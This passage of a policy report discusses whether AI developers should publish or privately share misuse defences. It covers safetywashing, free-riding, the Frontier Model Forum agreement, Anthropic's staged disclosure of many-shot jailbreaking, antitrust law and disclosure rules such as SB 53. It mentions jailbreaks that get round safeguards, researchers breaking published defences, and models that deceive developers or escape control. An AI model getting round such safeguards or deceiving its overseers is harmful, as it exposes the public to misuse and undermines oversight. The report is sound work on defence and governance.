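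The combination captured about 71% of the variation among the models. The researchers then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings. For comparison, the correlation between pairs of capability tests averaged 67.5%.

Several safety tests correlated with ability at least that strongly. The correlation was 78.7% for a test of how well models satisfy people's preferences in conversation, and 81.2% for a test of whether they repeat common misconceptions. Some tests of social bias had correlations below 40%, the researchers' threshold for a low correlation. Ren and colleagues warned of "safetywashing", in which companies present a more capable model as progress on safety.

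The study is about measuring safety, so it doesn't directly answer the question about publication. If more capable models score higher on a safety test, a developer may be able to improve its score just by building a larger model. That makes the test a poor measure of safety research, but it doesn't show that the research makes models more capable.

Ren and colleagues also give arguments for and against treating adversarial robustness as separate from general ability. Becoming resistant to poison doesn't make a person much more intelligent, so perhaps the two are separate. But driverless cars aren't robust enough for wide use, so a more robust car would in a sense be more capable. Ren and colleagues think such arguments are unreliable and that researchers should instead measure how robustness relates to ability. They also cite methods that made models much more robust without necessarily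 improving their general abilities.

Newer studies give more direct evidence because they compare the same model with and without a defence. When OpenAI trained a model on whose instructions to follow, the model's general ability stayed roughly the same. Microsoft's secure agent design and Beam's reinforcement learning for safety both reduced the amount of legitimate work completed. Classifiers and probes can block a model's answers but can't improve them. None of these studies set out to measure spillover into capabilities, but they give little reason to expect much of it.

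Unlike most robustness methods, longer reasoning also improves a model's other work. But developers already know this, so a paper on its security benefits adds little to their capabilities. The methods behind GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, might be more useful to a competitor, because running such a large training process probably teaches a company things it could use elsewhere. OpenAI could publish GPT-Red's results without the details of how it ran the training.

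Making a model easier to deploy doesn't necessarily make it more capable. A secure agent may complete fewer tasks but still be easier to sell, and Delaney and colleagues think that robustness will be key to further commercializing AI. The extra revenue could pay for larger models, as revenue from RLHF did. This effect is real but indirect, and many other product improvements would have it too.

Publication could also affect when companies release their models. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release while it strengthened the safeguards, and a competitor in the same position could release sooner if it had a design to copy. Publication makes the release safer if the competitor would otherwise have released the model with weak safeguards, but if it would have waited, publication brings a powerful model to the public earlier, although with better protection. The thin disclosures that Stein-Perlman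 found in 2025 suggest that releases with weak safeguards are common enough to matter.

### Do careless companies get a free ride?

Publishing a defence may also seem to reward companies that haven't done their share. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a possible benefit of secrecy. If careful companies kept their methods private, the others would need their own safety teams once customers or regulators demanded protection. Those teams would probably understand the defences better than people who had copied them. The companies would also have less money and time for making models more capable.

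In the invented example, this argument doesn't work for the rival that values a classifier at 6. Without a design to copy, that rival would go without a classifier rather than hire a safety team. Publication gives it no extra money for capabilities research, because it spends 2 on copying when it would otherwise have spent nothing. The argument does work for a rival that values the classifier at more than 10, since publication saves that company 8 to spend elsewhere. But that company isn't the careless one, because it would have protected its model anyway.

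Regulation could turn the first kind of company into the second by making a classifier more valuable to it. The author replies that careless companies would operate without the defence until the rules took effect. The author therefore thinks a world in which every company can use the same techniques is "strictly safer", even if some choose not to. If only some companies could use them, the most powerful AI might also end up with a company that has weaker safety standards than its competitors.

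"Strictly" is probably too strong, because a copied defence might lead a company to release a dangerous model sooner or to trust a safeguard it doesn't understand. But the argument for raising the minimum level of protection across companies is persuasive for misuse, because attackers can switch to the least guarded model. If careful companies withhold a defence to punish careless ones, much of the resulting harm falls on the victims of misuse.

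The claim that companies learn more by doing the work themselves has some support, since a company that only copies a design may miss later fixes. But a company that copies still needs a safety team, as Reflection found when it adapted OpenAI's method. Publication seems to reduce a safety team's work more than it replaces the team.

The post's author suggests that leaving careless companies to make their own mistakes may have another benefit, because an obvious failure can build support for better rules. The example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025. The author suggests this wouldn't have happened if xAI had used other companies' research to prevent it. This argument may be reasonable for offensive chatbot messages, but it is a bad reason to withhold a defence against biological weapons, because the failure that builds support for rules could be an attack.

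Free-riding could be a more serious problem if it discouraged companies from building defences at all. Suppose that the original developer also paid 10 to build its classifier. If it could keep the design private, it would build whenever the classifier was worth more than 10 to it. If it expected to publish, at a further cost of 4, it would build only if the classifier was worth more than 14, so it would not build one worth 12. Developers need much of their misuse prevention to sell their products, so many defences are probably worth building even with the added cost of publishing. The defences most likely to go unbuilt are those that protect the public but do little for customers, such as classifiers for rare but catastrophic requests.

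## Could developers share privately, or be required to disclose, instead?

A developer can tell its competitors about a defence in confidence instead of publishing it, and a government can require developers to disclose what they do. Both already happen, but as far as outsiders can tell, most of the information concerns threats, plans and test results, and little of it would let another developer build a safeguard.

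### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that also catalogued biology safeguards. In March 2025, all its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances" unique to the most advanced AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Only members could take part. In June 2026, the six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the executive director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026).

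The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate models, and how
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously

The list doesn't include defences, so a company that hears about a jailbreak this way may still have to work out its own fix. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also permits recipients to use the information for defensive work, such as improving safeguards against known attacks, generating training data that addresses known gaps, or strengthening their monitoring. They may use it only for safety and security, which should reassure companies worried about giving competitors a commercial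 advantage.

It is hard to know how much reassurance this provides, because the full agreement isn't public. One participant in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that outsiders can't tell how the Forum will enforce it, "if at all". They also can't tell how quickly members pass on a discovery, or whether a member can keep receiving information without contributing any. The participant still thinks a private channel could help, because a company's lawyers and press officers may approve sharing research with other developers that they wouldn't let the company publish.

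The Frontier Model Forum has described only in general terms what its members shared in the first year. Its February 2026 *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The protocols suggest that members shared some defensive knowledge, though the Forum doesn't explain what they were. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer dual-use questions about biology and cybersecurity, and datasets for testing the models. In May it added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gave no examples or figures that an outsider could check.

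The jailbreak collections are probably the most useful item, because members can train and test their classifiers on them without making working attacks public.

Members have also used the Forum to protect their business. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies share information through it to detect people who train imitation models on their products' answers. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part. The copying is a safety problem, and it also takes customers from the companies. They have a reason to cooperate because all three gain when any of them catches a copier, whereas a developer that gives a competitor a better classifier may get nothing back.

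### Who is left out

xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Reflection are not among the six. Models from DeepSeek and Mistral were among the most permissive in SecureBio's biology test, so the agreement doesn't reach some of the companies whose models would benefit most from better safeguards. Those companies might not have used the information anyway.

Forum members Google, Meta and OpenAI have all released open-weight models, but the Forum excludes most other companies that make them. It also excludes university researchers, who find many of the attacks and could check whether a shared defence works.

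In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and hoped to distribute tools too sensitive to publish. In May it was still working on the expansion. Even if the expansion succeeds, a small company that sells access to a biology model may wait a long time for an invitation.

Adding members also makes leaks more likely. Suppose that each company that receives a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it before everyone has fixed the problem, and that the companies' chances are independent. With $n$ recipients, the probability of at least one leak is

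$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a privately shared finding, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and 64% with fifty. The 2% is invented, but at any fixed rate the risk grows with the number of recipients, and a group small enough to keep a secret is too small to protect most of the world's models. The risk of a leak matters a lot for a working jailbreak and much less for the design of a probe.

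### Warning competitors before publishing

In staged disclosure, a developer shares its findings privately before publishing them. Anthropic did this in April 2024 with research on a jailbreak that worked on its own models and on those of other companies. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company had already shared the details in confidence with researchers at universities and competing companies, and had put protections on its own systems.

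Anthropic published the weakness together with an outline of what had helped against it. The most successful approach, checking and altering a request before the model read it, reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test. Another developer could learn from this where to put a defence and how well it might work, but would have to build its own.

The announcement is good evidence that competitors will warn each other about a shared weakness. It doesn't show that the warning gave them enough time to fix it, because it doesn't name the companies, give the date of the briefings, or report whether any of the companies had fixed the problem by April.

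In 2024 Anthropic presented this as its own initiative. The Forum has since made such warnings more routine. Before the March 2025 agreement, the Forum had tried out briefings on several jailbreaks Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's misuse reports, and had helped notify the relevant researchers at other member companies.

### Government institutes as go-betweens

A government testing institute can see weaknesses that no single company can, because it may test several companies' models. If the same attack works on two of them, the institute can warn both companies without telling either about the other's system. When the American and British institutes tested Anthropic's classifiers, Anthropic gave them its detailed policy and a list of known vulnerabilities, which it would presumably be less willing to give a competitor. The accounts published by Anthropic and the British institute describe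 the institutes helping the company they tested, but not passing one company's defence on to another.

Congress has never formally authorized the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft bill, released in June 2026, would authorize both the institute and $100 million a year in funding for three years. CAISI would evaluate models and write voluntary guidelines and best practices, through which it could share what it learns with developers outside the Forum.

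The Trump administration has also created new channels. An executive order in June asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It also called for a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity, and in July the White House announced one called Gold Eagle. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as coordinating work on cybersecurity problems that AI discovers. These are mostly flaws in ordinary software, so a company with a better way to stop jailbreaks would need a different channel, or a broader mandate for Gold Eagle.

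Developers also have a reason to be careful about what they tell a government. In June, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models from the public, although the Commerce Department lifted them by the end of the month. A company that reports a weakness in its own safeguards might fear similar treatment. The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or requires them to file a formal report. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company must notify an authority after something specific has gone wrong.

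### What competition law allows

Companies sometimes give competition law as a reason not to talk to each other about safety. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that tell each other their planned prices can raise them together at customers' expense, but companies that tell each other about a new kind of attack don't create the same danger.

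In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce these laws, said in a joint statement on cybersecurity that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished this information, which included warning signs of an attack and defensive measures, from information about prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

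That article makes a similar distinction for AI. Exchanges about model vulnerabilities, malicious users, incidents and defensive techniques resemble the sharing that the 2014 statement covers. It is riskier to exchange information about capabilities, release dates, training budgets, deployment conditions and technical standards, because competitors are supposed to make those decisions independently.

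On this reading, Anthropic could send OpenAI the design of a classifier with fairly little legal risk. The two companies would take a larger legal risk if they agreed that neither would release a model until both had such a classifier, though that agreement might do more for safety. Sharing information in the Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, also needs some care, since a company could use it to learn what a competitor is about to release. The Forum says it designed its legal arrangements to comply with competition law.

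The debate intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow antitrust exemption to let AI companies cooperate on safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies shared this concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

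OpenAI has taken a similar position. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Much of the disagreement is about whether companies may jointly slow down. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate published in November, includes a question about competitors that agree on "slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities". A company that only wants to share a defence is in a much safer position.

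Official guidance would make that position clearer. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, said in September that the government was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI. He offered to meet any leading developer with a concern, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. This suggests that fear of prosecution may not be the main thing stopping companies from sharing defences. But cautious lawyers might have preferred not to attract attention, because a predecessor of Woodward's had said in April that the division was monitoring information-sharing among AI companies, as reported in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

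Guidance would also leave companies open to private lawsuits, because it binds only the agencies that issue it. Courts may find it persuasive but can disagree. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a September case in which four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google of agreeing to slow AI development. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The case shows how quickly public discussion of cooperation can lead to a lawsuit, although it isn't about sharing defences.

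In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a stronger form of protection, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would set out how competition law applies when companies share information about the risks of advanced models. In endorsements published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), one supporter lists the risks covered as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and foreign adversaries, and Google adds that companies could collaborate on standards and benchmarks. Another supporter, quoted by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), argues that without the legal risk, companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

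The bill has made little progress on its own. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action since the bill was introduced. Senators also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but it is uncertain whether that will become law. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate hadn't begun debating the defence bill by early November.

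An older law already gives companies some protection when they exchange signs of a cyberattack or measures to stop one. It isn't clear how much work on jailbreaks would qualify, since asking a chatbot about a virus isn't breaking into a computer. Congress had extended the law only until 11 December 2026. The House version of the defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI.

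Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027 and run without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Such a body could turn one company's defence into a requirement for every member. It would also bring the three companies closer to the exchanges that worry competition officials, because a standard that only the largest developers can afford to meet would keep others out of the market.

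### What developers already have to reveal

Private sharing depends on companies being willing to share. Disclosure rules don't, but current ones mostly require a developer to explain its approach to safety and report some results. They don't require it to release a method that others could copy.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain what part outside evaluators played. A company could probably comply by saying that it uses classifiers, account checks and red-teaming, and summarizing how it tested them. A competitor would learn that these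 safeguards exist but would get no training data, formulas or code.

SB 53 also permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe, as far as those concerns allow, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. Officials could examine that version later, but competitors still couldn't see it.

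Other developers would probably learn little about new jailbreaks from the incident reports the law requires. A developer generally has 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the definition mainly covers actual harm and models that escape control or deceive their developers. A new jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone would usually not count, though it may be what other developers most need to know about. The office will publish only anonymous, combined information about the incidents.

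The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires more detail, but most of it goes to officials. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report must describe the model's safeguards and their limitations, and explain why the safeguards are sufficient.

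The public gets less information, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code's examples of safeguards include input and output filters, as well as tools that others can use to reduce a model's risks. A guard model might qualify as such a tool, but the code doesn't require anyone to release one.

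The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is the weakest source of defences of the three. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a form of self-policing. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might usefully discover that a company's classifier doesn't work, but the reported terms don't oblige the company to tell its competitors how to build a better one. Since the company doesn't have to publish that material at all, redaction hardly matters.

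Congress may replace some of these rules. The proposed FRONTIER Act would make companies publish information about their largest models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The office of one of the bill's authors says it would bring the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Like SB 53, the bill seems aimed more at informing the public and regulators than at helping other engineers.

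### How the channels compare

| Channel | Reach | Speed | Risk of leakage | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Everyone, including open-weight developers and academics | Often slow, because of writing and internal approval | Total, since attackers can read it too | Anyone can test the defence |
| Sharing through the Forum | Six companies | Potentially fast, but the Forum gives no figures | Limited, and rising with each new member | Only the members can check it |
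| Government institute | Developers that work with the institute | Can come before a model's release | Limited if the institute keeps it confidential | Institute staff can check it |
| Mandatory disclosure | Detail goes to officials or auditors, and a summary to the public | Usually tied to a release or an incident | Low, because developers can redact | Officials can check it, and the public can compare promises with conduct |

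Private sharing works best for a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. Publishing the information is dangerous, and a few days' warning may help other developers more than a polished paper several months later.

The lack of scrutiny is a more serious problem for a defence. Nasr and colleagues could retest 12 defences, and break most of them, because the inventors had published them. If they had been shared only within the Forum, members' red-teamers might have caught the weaknesses, but nobody outside the Forum could have confirmed that the red-teamers had looked for them.

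Mandatory disclosure can reach a company that wouldn't share anything voluntarily, and it can also make that company want a defence more. In the last section's invented example, a competitor that valued a classifier at less than the cost of copying it would ignore even a free design. If the law made that competitor publish how often its model resisted attacks and how often it refused legitimate requests, customers and regulators could see the results. A classifier would then be worth more to the competitor, giving it a reason to use designs that others had already published, without the law forcing anyone to reveal a new one. GovAI's proposed standard for biology safeguards includes figures of this kind, but SB 53 doesn't specify them, so a company can comply with SB 53 even if its safeguards are hard to compare with other companies'.
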